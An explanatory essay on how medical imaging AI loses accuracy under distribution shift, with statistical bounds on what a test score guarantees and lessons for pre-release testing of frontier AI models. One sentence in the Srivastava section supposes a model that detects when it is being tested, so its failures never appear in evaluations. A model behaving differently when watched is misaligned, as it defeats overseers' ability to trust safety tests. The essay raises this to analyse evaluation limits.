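# What failures of medical imaging AI in the clinic imply for trusting AI evaluations under distribution shift

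## How diagnostic AI is tested and what changes in a clinic

Diagnostic imaging AI is software that reads a medical image, such as a photograph of the retina or cervix or a microscope image of a stained blood smear, and returns a judgement about disease. Most current systems use deep learning, a method in which a program adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers match experts' answers for a large set of example images. Many of these systems do as well as specialists in published tests. Some then do worse in clinics with different cameras, dyes or patients, while others keep their accuracy. Researchers call the underlying problem distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases used to build or test a system and the cases it is used on in practice.

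Anyone who tests a general-purpose AI model before release faces a version of the same problem. Medicine is a good place to study it because doctors can often check a system's answers in the clinic against an independent diagnosis and compare the result with the earlier test score.

### From labelled photographs to a fixed threshold

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, and it can cause blindness. Screening programmes look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues described one of the best-known systems for reading these photographs in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (2016). They collected 128,175 images from EyePACS, a screening network in the United States, and from three eye hospitals in India. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each image three to seven times.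 An image counted as "referable" if it showed moderate or worse retinopathy, or signs of swelling near the centre of the retina (macular oedema).

The system is a mathematical function with 22 million adjustable parameters that converts the pixels of a photograph into a number between 0 and 1. During training, a program compared that number with the doctors' grade, changed the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times over the whole training set. The team, most of them at Google, trained on 80% of the images and kept 20% as a "tuning set", which they used to decide when to stop training and how best to prepare the images. The final score was the average output of ten networks.

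To turn a score between 0 and 1 into a decision, the team needed an operating threshold, the score above which the system calls a case positive. They chose two thresholds on the development data before the test. One gave a specificity of about 98%, close to that of the doctors. The other, meant for screening, gave a sensitivity of 97%.

They then tested the system on images that had played no part in training or tuning, which is the usual order of work. The word "validation" can cause confusion here. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) explain in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that machine-learning researchers divide their data into a training set, a "validation set" for use during development and a held-out test set, while in medicine "validation" usually means the test itself. Castro and colleagues also warn that teams often reuse the same test set through many rounds of development.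 Information from the test set then leaks into the system, and the score becomes a less accurate estimate of performance on new cases.

### What the scores measure

One of the two test sets, EyePACS-1, was a random sample from the same American network. It held 8,788 images of readable quality. The reference standard, meaning the judgement that a study takes as the correct answer, was the majority vote of eight ophthalmologists, who found 683 images referable and 8,105 not. At the stricter threshold the counts of Gulshan and colleagues work out as follows:

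- Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the test flags: 617 of 683, or 90.3%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears: 7,955 of 8,105, or 98.1%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the disease: 617 of 767, or 80%.

At the screening threshold, sensitivity rose to 97.5% and specificity fell to 93.4%. Because healthy eyes far outnumber diseased ones, this seemingly small fall in specificity lowers the positive predictive value to about 55%.

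Another measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that the system scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on a threshold. The system reached 0.991 on EyePACS-1 and 0.990 on the other test set, Messidor-2, which came from three French hospitals. Sensitivity at the stricter threshold was 90.3% on the American images and 87.0% on the French ones. This gap could be due to chance, since only 254 of the French images were referable. But the similar AUROCs do not rule out a real difference in sensitivity, because AUROC measures only how well the system ranks cases. If a new camera lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC would not change, but the system would miss more disease at the same threshold.

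All these figures depend on the quality of the reference standard. On EyePACS-1, all eight doctors agreed on just 19.6% of the referable images. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, asked three retinal specialists to discuss every disputed image until they reached consensus. Working alone, each specialist had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse disease. Their majority vote had identified 88.1%.

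The choice of how to decide the correct grade can greatly change the reported result. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested a later version of the system on Thai images in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. They mostly accepted a grade as correct if the system and the local grader agreed, and they measured a sensitivity of 96.8%. Specialists then reviewed a sample of the agreed grades and found that some were wrong. The team estimated that sensitivity would have been 86.2% if specialists had reviewed all of them.

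A study can exclude ungradable images, the ones too poor to read, but a clinic still has to decide what to do for those patients. The EyePACS-1 figures above leave out 1,158 such images. When Gulshan and colleagues counted an ungradable image as a reason for referral in a second analysis, specificity at the screening threshold fell from 93.4% to 84.0%.

### Internal and external validation

Internal validation tests a system on the patient population that supplied its development data, often by randomly splitting one dataset. Machine-learning researchers call roughly the same thing in-distribution evaluation. External validation, strictly defined, uses cases from a site, device or population not used in development. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the term more loosely to include testing on later patients from the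 same place.

EyePACS-1 is close to an internal test set, because the EyePACS network had also supplied development images. Messidor-2 was external for the 2016 system, but a year later Krause and colleagues included it in the development data for the next version. Whether a test set is external therefore depends on where the system's development data came from, and a reader cannot tell this from the test set's name.

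Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that random splitting is less rigorous than its reputation suggests. The two halves contain different patients but come from the same source, so they share its cameras, working practices and mistakes. An external test is more informative, but Van Calster and colleagues call it "only a snapshot" of one place and period. Both groups object to calling a model "validated", because performance varies with place and time and no single study can settle how well a model performs.

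### In the clinic

In the clinic, a nurse or technician takes the picture, as Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed in Thailand (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). Several conditions differ from the test set at once.

A clinic may use a handheld camera instead of a table-top one and photograph patients without dilating their pupils. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, a 2022 paper on community screening, cites a drop of about 20% in the proportion of gradable images under those conditions. Lighting also varies between clinics, and Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, describes blurs and dark areas that lead a cautious system to reject an image. The operator's skill also affects image quality. In malaria microscopy, staining affects the image much as lighting does in eye photography.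 A technician dyes a blood film so that the parasites stand out, and the colours depend on the batch of dye, the acidity of the water and the time the slide spends in it.

People at a specialist hospital are also more often ill, and more obviously ill, than people at a village screening day. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, lists the internet connection among the practical obstacles, along with camera faults and operator errors. A slow connection does not change the system's accuracy, but it can delay the result until after the patient has gone home. Neither sensitivity nor specificity measures that delay.

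### Three kinds of shift

It helps to sort these differences by what they do to the relation between the picture, X, and the correct answer, Y.

Covariate shift is a change in the pictures, P(X), while the correct answer for any given picture, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, the National Cancer Institute's 2019 press release *AI approach outperformed human experts in identifying cervical precancer* describes a system that researchers trained on more than 60,000 digitised photographs from a 1990s study in Costa Rica. It reached an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.71 for the conventional Pap test. Health workers were to use it with a mobile phone or similar camera. A phone picture differs in colour and sharpness from a scanned photograph, but the woman's diagnosis is the same in both. The researchers therefore planned to train the system further on images from a variety of cameras. As Castro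 and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation that the training data lack.

Prevalence shift is a change in the share of people who have the disease, P(Y), while diseased and healthy eyes each look the same as before. In Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues' images, the share with moderate or worse retinopathy ranged from about 6% in one Thai health region to 32% in another. Development data can differ even more from practice, because developers often add diseased cases so that the system has enough to learn from. Gulshan and colleagues did this, and 28.1% of their development images were referable, compared with 7.8% in EyePACS-1.

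Under concept shift, the correct label for the same image changes. In the study by Krause and colleagues, some of the specialists began by treating fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre of the retina as referable macular oedema, although the study's protocol set the limit at one. (A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye.) A deposit at one and a half disc diameters was therefore a referral under only one of the rules, and no improvement in image reading could satisfy both. Castro and colleagues see no clear technical remedy for concept shift; someone may have to relabel the data.

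A change in disease prevalence and a change of scanner need different remedies. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) note in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that recalibrating the scores can often correct for a change in prevalence, but may make matters worse if the real cause is a new scanner. The two are hard to tell apart because either can alter the spread of scores in a similar way, and images in routine use come without correct answers. Monitoring only the scores can also miss changes. In one of the team's experiments, with samples of 250 mammography exams, a monitor that compared the system's outputs caught only 25% of the changes in scanner mix. Monitors that compared image features caught at least 80% if a trained network extracted those features.

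### The same system at two prevalences

Prevalence shift is the easiest of the three to work through by hand. Take a system with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and suppose that both figures hold exactly in two places. In one, 20% of the people tested have the disease; in the other, 2% do. For every 1,000 people:

| | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
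| Of these, flagged | 180 | 18 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| Of these, flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 220, or 82% | 18 of 67, or 27% |

The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

The system has not changed, but its flags, which were right four times out of five in the first setting, are wrong almost three times out of four in the second. Its clear results have become more reliable. Of the 780 people it clears in the first setting, 20 have the disease, compared with 2 of 933 in the second. Real data show the same effect. At the stricter threshold used by Gulshan and colleagues, 91% of flagged images were truly referable in the French set, where prevalence was 14.6%, against 80% in the American set, where it was 7.8%, even though sensitivity was slightly lower on the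 French images.

Sensitivity and specificity may not stay constant when the patient population changes. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer in which 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the specialist centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. AUROC does not depend directly on prevalence, so malignant and benign tumours were probably harder to tell apart at the other centres.

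### Frontier models and their tests before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Unlike the retinal system, which answers a few fixed questions about one kind of picture, it accepts almost any request in words, and often images as well. It can write text or code, or operate other software on a user's behalf. Developers train it on very large collections of text and other data, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests.

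Pre-deployment evaluation is the set of tests that the developer, or an outside body such as a government institute, runs on an AI model before release. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with answers that a program or a human grader can check. Others measure dangerous capabilities, such as how much the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Testers also place the model in staged situations to see whether it deceives people or oversteps its instructions, and they try many ways to make it produce forbidden material, which is called red-teaming. The developer weighs the results, sometimes against limits it set beforehand, and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or wait.

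An AI evaluation has roughly the same parts as a diagnostic study. The test tasks correspond to the held-out photographs, and the scoring rule to the reference standard. After release, the model gets requests that no tester wrote, the proportion of users who mean harm changes, and the right answer is different in some settings.

In both fields, a pass shows how a system behaved under the conditions of the test. Certification also requires grounds for believing that failures will stay within a stated limit in a stated setting, for example that the system will miss no more than one in ten referable cases at a given clinic. Mathematical guarantees of this kind exist, but they depend on assumptions about how the test cases relate to later ones. When those assumptions are in doubt, what can we infer from a pass?

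## What theory says a test score can guarantee

A test with no failures supports an upper limit on a system's failure rate for cases from the same source. Suppose the system passes n test cases, each drawn independently from that source, and its true failure rate on that source is π. The probability of passing all n cases is then (1 − π)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, set this probability equal to a chosen small number and solve for π. If that number is 5%, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A system with a failure rate above this limit would pass all n cases less than 5% of the time.

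If a test of n cases produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero failures in 3,000 cases therefore puts the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons for samples of more than 30, as a reminder that a complication nobody has seen yet can still happen.

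Here n counts only the cases where the failure in question could occur, which for missed disease are the diseased cases. The EyePACS-1 test set held 683 referable images among 8,788, so even a system that caught all 683 could have a miss rate of up to about 0.44%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 referable images, or about 38,600 images in all at the same prevalence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of 3,000 test images came from one make of camera and the system failed on none of them, its failure rate on that camera could still be as high as 5%.

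Most systems fail sometimes, and a related result, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to them. For n independent cases, the probability that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). With 8,788 images, the measured error rate is within 1.5 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. Neither result requires knowing how the system works.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to the 95% limit because it leaves out what people already know, and because a deliberately cautious figure can mislead when used in later calculations. They want the analyst to state a prior, meaning a probability for each possible failure rate before the test, and update it on the results. This can give a better estimate for the hospital that supplied the test cases. The analyst would also need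 a prior about how hospitals differ to estimate the failure rate at another hospital.

### Where the argument breaks

The expression (1 − π)^n uses the same failure rate, π, for every test case. The failure rate at a new clinic is a different number, π′, which does not appear in the calculation. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) notes that Hoeffding's inequality likewise does not hold when the training cases come from one setting and the later cases from another, so the usual bound on error fails too.

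The gap can be large. A system might fail on every image of one kind and on no others. If 1 in 1,000 images at the test hospital are of that kind, a sample of 3,000 will contain none of them about 5% of the time, and the system will then get a perfect score. Its failure rate at that hospital is still 1 in 1,000, as the rule allows. But if 30% of the images at a new clinic are of that kind, the system will fail on 30% of the images there.

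*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) generalizes this argument. If a kind of input makes up a share ε of the test source, a tester needs about ln(1/η)/ε random cases to see it at least once with probability 1 − η. For ε = 1/1,000 and η = 5%, that is the familiar 3,000. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow, then used where it snows on nearly every trip.

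Srivastava also proves a lower limit on the error in estimating risk in use. Suppose the critical inputs make up 1 in 10,000 test cases and half of all cases in use, and an unsafe model fails on all of them while a safe one never does. After 1,000 random tests, any method of estimating the failure rate in use will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the two models. This worst case assumes that the models behave identically on all other inputs. Testers who choose their own inputs can try conditions they think might matter, such as snow for a self-driving car, and Srivastava proves a comparably large error for them only by assuming that cryptography hides the critical inputs. A model that can detect when it is being tested would be an extreme example of the same problem, because the critical inputs would never occur in a test.

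### A bound on error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what else we need to know before an old score can limit the error in a new setting. They call the old setting the source and the new one the target. For any rule h in a class H of possible rules,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The source error is the ordinary test result, expressed as an error rate.

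The divergence, d, measures how much the inputs differ between the settings, counting only differences that could matter to rules in H. Any two rules in H disagree at some rate on source images and at some rate on target images. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. It doesn't depend on the correct answers, so a team can estimate it from unlabelled images. The team mixes photographs from both cameras and trains a classifier of a suitable type to guess which camera took each one. ½d is one minus the sum of the best classifier's error rates for the two cameras. If that classifier is wrong about 40% of the photographs from each camera, ½d is 0.2, and the bound allows for 20 extra percentage points of error. If it is never wrong, ½d is 1 and the bound allows any error rate.

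The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H can achieve. It is large when the same images have different correct answers in the two settings, as under the one- and two-disc-diameter limits for fatty deposits. If the two sites used different limits, and 5% of images at each site contained a deposit between those limits, any rule would be wrong about each of those images at one site or the other, so λ would be at least 5%.

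To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on the target than on the source, and on the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus the errors of h* on the source and target, which sum to λ.

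Since λ includes an error rate on the target, nobody can measure it without correct answers from the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues expect differences in labelling to be small in practice, and they say that their bound is relative to λ rather than absolute.

The bound is also too loose to give a meaningful number for a modern network, so it is more useful as a list of what can go wrong. Estimating d from m unlabelled images per setting adds a term of roughly 4√(2D·ln(2m)/m), where D measures how flexible the class of rules is. Even if D is only one million, which is modest for a network with 22 million parameters, and there are 128,000 images from each setting, the term is about 56, whereas an error rate cannot exceed 1.

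### Two rules with the same score

A toy case shows why more testing in the old setting may not help. It simplifies an example from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). One feature always matches the correct answer, and another only tends to accompany it.

Suppose every photograph of a diseased eye in the development data shows a lesion. Each of these photographs also has a yellow tint, perhaps because staff in the treatment ward used a different flash setting. Photographs of healthy eyes have neither. One rule flags photographs with a lesion, and another flags photographs with a tint. The clinic then buys a new camera, which tints half of all photographs regardless of the patient.

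| Image | Correct answer | Share, old camera | Share, new camera | Lesion rule | Tint rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion and tint | Diseased | 50% | 25% | Flags | Flags |
| Lesion, no tint | Diseased | 0% | 25% | Flags | Clears |
| Tint, no lesion | Healthy | 0% | 25% | Clears | Flags |
| Neither | Healthy | 50% | 25% | Clears | Clears |

Both rules have perfect sensitivity and specificity on the old camera. On the new one, the lesion rule remains perfect, but the tint rule detects only half of the diseased eyes and clears only half of the healthy ones, which is no better than a coin toss. The tint is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the development data but has no lasting link to that answer.

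Another million photographs from the old camera would not separate the two rules, because both rules give the same answer to every picture that camera produces. The 3/n rule would correctly certify both for that camera. A tester could separate them by removing the tint digitally, but that means testing on pictures the old camera never took. We also can't assume that training will find the right rule. Garg and colleagues cite earlier proofs that simple classifiers trained on a finite sample tend to give some weight to the misleading feature even when the other feature would be enough. Researchers call it underspecification when many models fit the development data and its test set equally well but behave differently elsewhere, and they have measured it in real systems.

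If H contains just these two rules, the bound's ½d term is 0.5, because the rules never disagree on the old camera and disagree on half the images from the new one. λ is zero, because the lesion rule is perfect on both cameras. The bound therefore allows each rule an error of up to 50% on the new camera, which is the tint rule's actual error but far above the lesion rule's error of zero.

Unlabelled photographs from the new camera would show that the two rules disagree, but not which one is correct. The data do not rule out that the yellowing is a real sign of disease and the "lesion" is a speck of dust on the old lens. Medical knowledge would settle the question in this example, but it helps less with a network of 22 million parameters, because none of them is labelled as representing a lesion or a tint.

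In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) build their proofs on pairs of possibilities that both fit every labelled example from the source and every unlabelled example from the target, but call for opposite answers on the target. Whatever rule a learning method produces, its error rates under the two possibilities add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher. Collecting more data of the same sort does not help. The proofs cover any learning method that has no labelled examples from the target.

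They also show that covariate shift is a weaker assumption than it sounds. In one example, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all healthy, and the target only the even-numbered points, all diseased. Each available rule divides the line at a single cut-off. The two sets interleave so closely that d is almost zero, and covariate shift holds because no point has two different answers. Yet the rule that calls everything healthy is right about every point in the source and wrong about every point in the target.

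Similarly, two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, so the covariate shift assumption that identical pictures have identical answers is hardly ever tested. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs both similar inputs and a small λ. Assuming covariate shift cannot replace either.

### The same data, two error rates

Garg and colleagues state when a classifier's accuracy can be estimated in a new setting. Suppose we know everything about the source, including the correct answers, and everything about the target except the correct answers. If we assume nothing about the classifier, we can determine its accuracy on the target only if our other assumptions allow just one possible relationship between inputs and correct answers in the target. Different assumptions can lead to different accuracy estimates from the same data.

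In a made-up example, a system flags any photograph with a dark spot and clears the rest. In testing, it flags 450 of 500 people with the disease and 100 of 500 healthy people, so 82% of its flags are correct. At a new clinic, it flags 270 of 1,000 people, and nobody has checked which of the 1,000 have the disease.

If the change is a prevalence shift, sensitivity is still 90% and specificity still 80%, so 270 flags imply a prevalence of 10%. Only 90 of the flags are then correct, which gives a positive predictive value of 33%, and the overall error rate is 19%. If the change is a covariate shift, 82% of patients with a spot still have the disease, so about 221 of the flags are correct and the overall error rate is 13%. The 270 flags are equally consistent with both shifts, so a method that gives the right error rate under one assumption must give the wrong one under the other.

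### When a score does carry over

Despite these results, guarantees are possible if we accept some assumptions. Suppose that covariate shift holds and that no input is more than B times as common in use as in testing. Each input's contribution to the error rate is its frequency multiplied by the probability of error on it. In use, the frequency grows at most B-fold and the probability of error stays the same. Therefore

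error in use ≤ B × error in testing.

A system with 1% error in testing and B = 20 has at most 20% error in use. It would reach 20% if all its errors were on inputs that became 20 times as common.

If there are no failures in n test cases, the 3/n rule and the factor B together limit the failure rate in use to about 3B/n. With B = 20, zero failures in 3,000 cases gives a limit of 2%. Getting back to a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take 60,000 cases without a failure.

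If an input occurs in use but never in testing, B is infinite and there is no bound. This happens in the toy case, because the old camera never produced a lesion without a tint. A very small overlap barely helps. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the old camera's images had been mismatched, half with a lesion but no tint and half with a tint but no lesion. The tint rule would then have an error rate of 0.01% on the old camera. Mismatched images are 5,000 times as common on the new camera, so the bound there is 5,000 × 0.01% = 50%, which is also the tint rule's actual error rate. The rule would still make no errors on a test of 3,000 images from the old camera about three times in four.

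A team can estimate the error rate in use, rather than assume the worst, by weighting each old test case by how common its kind is in use relative to the test. The estimate is correct on average if the weights are right and the test data cover every kind of input seen in use, but it can be very unstable. If a kind of image makes up 1% of a 3,000-image test and 20% of use, just 30 test cases carry a fifth of the total weight. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri describe simple cases where weighting fails, and prove guarantees for weights that have an upper limit or whose squares have a finite average. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that, with inputs as complex as images, the old data often do not cover the inputs seen in use.

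The weights are usually unknown. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the earlier theory assumed either that these ratios had an upper limit or that researchers knew them exactly. The paper gives a method for estimating ratios without such a limit from unlabelled data and proves how fast the estimates improve with more data, but it still assumes covariate shift. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled and come from the target.

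Some developers try to remove the difference between cameras by training a network until its internal features have similar distributions in both settings. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is small, but the network still fails in the new setting because the link between disease and features has changed.

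In practice, unlabelled data can still give good estimates of accuracy on new data. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence cut-off so that the share of old test cases below it equals the old error rate, then use the share of new cases below the same cut-off to estimate the new error rate. On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, the estimates missed the true accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points under natural shifts, such as a switch to a newly collected version of the set. In a separate test that covered 200 ImageNet categories and included artistic renditions of the objects, the average miss was 1.45 points. When the new images showed subtypes absent from training, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal within a known category, the average miss was between 6.6 and 18.3 points, depending on the dataset.

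Their theory helps explain the difference. In their two-feature model, the method works when only the strength of the misleading link changes, but it can overestimate accuracy when the reliable feature becomes fainter. It also needs old cases in which the misleading link failed. If the link held in 99% of those old cases, their 95% guarantee would require about 88,000 cases, and the number grows without limit as that share approaches 100%.

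*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) takes another approach. Its algorithms use labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and either return a classifier with a guarantee for the target or reject the task. One compares averages, spreads and more complicated statistics of the source and target inputs, and rejects if they differ too much. Another looks for inputs on which rules that fit the training data could still disagree, and rejects if the target contains too many of them. In the toy case, the lesion and tint rules disagree on half the new images, so this second algorithm would reject the task.

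These algorithms assume nothing about how target inputs are distributed, which is an advance on B. But acceptance is guaranteed only when the inputs have the same distribution in both settings, so a clinic with a new camera may get a refusal. The efficient versions in the 2023 paper cover fairly simple rules, such as decision trees, and well-behaved training data. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to some neural networks. In both papers the guarantee depends on λ when no single rule fits both settings perfectly, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm of this type can avoid this dependence.

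### What a certificate has to name

A certificate that carries a score from one setting to another has to specify the source of the test cases, the setting it applies to, and the assumptions that connect the two. The B-fold bound has three main assumptions.

| Assumption | How testers can check it |
|---|---|
| The test cases are independent draws from the stated source | Records of how staff selected the cases |
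| No kind of input is more than B times as common in use as in testing | Partly, with unlabelled inputs from both settings |
| The same input calls for the same answer in both settings | Correct answers from the new setting; otherwise an argument from medical knowledge and grading rules |

A certificate based on the Ben-David bound would need a value for d and an upper limit on λ. Unlabelled images can in principle provide the value for d, but not the limit on λ.

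B is harder to check than the table implies, because every photograph is unique and testers have to group images into kinds before they can compare frequencies. The groups must reflect everything that affects the system's answers, including features with no medical meaning. In the toy case, a team that grouped images only by lesion would find the same 50% frequency on both cameras and set B at 1, although the tint rule's error had risen from zero to 50%. Testers can also miss rare kinds. If a kind is missing from a sample of 3,000 unlabelled images, they can conclude from the 3/n rule only that it probably makes up less than 1 in 1,000 of the images they sampled from.

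Running a new test where the system will work is often simpler. If the system catches all of 300 randomly chosen diseased cases at the new clinic, its miss rate there is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Reaching the same limit with diseased cases from the old site would take 6,000 cases without a miss if B is 20, and the team would still have to defend B and the assumption that the right answers have not changed. The local test needs neither assumption, but it needs a sound reference standard, and its result applies only while the clinic's cameras and patients stay much the same. It can also be expensive, because at a prevalence of 2%, finding 300 diseased people means examining about 15,000.

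## Experiments that change the camera, the stain or the hospital

The yellow tint is a made-up example. To learn whether real systems fail in the same way, researchers change one thing, such as the camera, and keep everything else as constant as they can. If accuracy then falls, the change caused the fall. Few studies manage to change only one thing, so it matters what else changed.

### A new phone in six countries

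The cervical imaging system that Hu and colleagues described in 2019 reached an AUROC of 0.91. Human expert review reached 0.69, according to the National Cancer Institute. The test cases came from the same group of about 9,400 Costa Rican women as the training photographs, so the test did not measure how the system would perform with another camera.

In *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024) tested a later system of the same type on images from a new camera, a Samsung Galaxy J8 phone. They had developed the system on 17,013 images of 9,462 women from five earlier studies, which used digital single-lens reflex cameras or a cerviscope, a camera made for photographing the cervix. It classifies images as normal, indeterminate or "precancer+", which includes cancer. The phone images were 1,669 pictures of 580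 women in Bolivia, Brazil, Cameroon, El Salvador, Kenya and Thailand. The reference standard was based mainly on biopsies and tests for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes most cervical cancer.

The team ran three tests:

| Training images | Test images | AUROC, normal against the rest | AUROC, precancer against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older cameras | Older cameras | 0.88 | 0.82 |
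| Older cameras | Phone, six countries | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Older cameras, plus phone images from five countries | Phone, Bolivia | 0.70 | 0.79 |

In the second test the classifier labelled no image as normal, although 598 of them were, so every healthy woman would have got a result of indeterminate or worse.

Ahmed and colleagues concluded that changing the device hurts the classifier's performance more than changing the country. When they plotted the features that the network computes from each image, the phone images formed a separate cluster, in which images from the six countries overlapped. From this they inferred that a clinic in a new country could use the classifier without retraining, as long as the training set included images from its type of camera. NCI, which supported the work, repeats the finding about devices and countries without qualification in a summary.

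The evidence for that ranking is weak. All the pictures from the only new device came from a new country, so the fall from 0.82 to 0.60 mixes the effects of the two changes. The women were also selected differently. Those in Brazil already had biopsy-confirmed lesions and were about to have surgery, while those in Cameroon, Kenya and Thailand had tested positive on a health worker's visual inspection of the cervix. Photographing the same women with both cameras at one visit would have isolated the device's effect.

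The Bolivian test separates the effect of country from the effect of device, because the retraining had included pictures from that phone. But the test included only 88 women, 15 of them with precancer. If each woman counts once, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.93 around the 0.79. The interval around the 0.70 is about 0.59 to 0.81, which includes the original classifier's score of 0.65, achieved with no phone images in training. The test set also changed between the second and third rows, from six countries to one.

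In a further experiment, the team added women from the phone dataset to the training set in steps and tested each new model on the same 230 other women. With 65 women added, the model misclassified 65.7% of the test cases. With 350 added, it misclassified 27.8%, and both AUROCs levelled off at around 0.9. The improvement was uneven, and the share of cases with the worst error, confusing normal with precancer, fell only from 7.8% to 6.0%. Accuracy on the older cameras held up throughout.

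The mix of cases in each country, rather than a fix for the device problem, could explain these results. Brazil supplied 154 of the 219 women with precancer and no healthy women. In Cameroon, 2 of 100 women had precancer. By Ahmed and colleagues' counts, ranking all 580 women only by the share of precancer in their country would give an AUROC of 0.92 for precancer. A model trained on phone images from all six countries could therefore score about 0.9 by recognising where a picture was taken.

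Nothing shows that the retrained models did this, and the overlap between countries in the team's plot is some evidence against it. But Bolivia was the only phone test in which this shortcut could not have worked, because all the women came from one country, and the scores there were 0.70 and 0.79. The difference could be due to geography, the loss of the shortcut or noise from a small sample. The experiment shows that the classifier failed on phone images from new clinics and that training on such images helped. It does not show whether the change of phone or the change of clinics reduced performance more. A later study covered nine countries, but separating the two causes also requires more than one new device.

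Phones may work well enough for this task if developers train models for them. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Cervical Cancer Screening on Images Taken during Visual Inspection*, a systematic review, found no loss of performance with phones and other portable cameras. But most of the studies it covers used small, highly selected image sets, and most gave no confidence intervals.

### Consistent answers can be wrong

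The classifier gave consistent results on phone pictures even though its accuracy fell sharply. Ahmed and colleagues converted its output to a severity score from 0 to 2 and compared scores for repeat pictures of the same woman at the same visit. The 95% limits of agreement, the range that should contain 95% of the differences between repeat scores, were 0.24 on the older cameras and 0.36 on the phone, which is still narrow on a scale of 2. After the first round of retraining, when the classifier got almost two thirds of cases wrong, no woman received "normal" for one picture and "precancer" for another.

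This is what we should expect if the camera is causing the errors. Two pictures from one phone share its colours and sharpness, so if these skew the first score, they skew the second in the same direction. Repeating a test reveals errors that vary from picture to picture, but not errors that all the pictures share, so even a classifier that labelled every woman indeterminate would give perfectly repeatable results.

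In the preprint of the study, Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2023) credit the model's consistency largely to selecting for repeatability and using Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several runs of a network with different parts switched off at random. On the phone, the final design had limits of agreement of 0.41, compared with 0.75 for a simpler two-class model without dropout. This improvement is useful because a doctor cannot use a test that changes its answer with every picture. But a clinic that checked its new phone by photographing each patient twice would have found nothing wrong.

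### Stain and scanner

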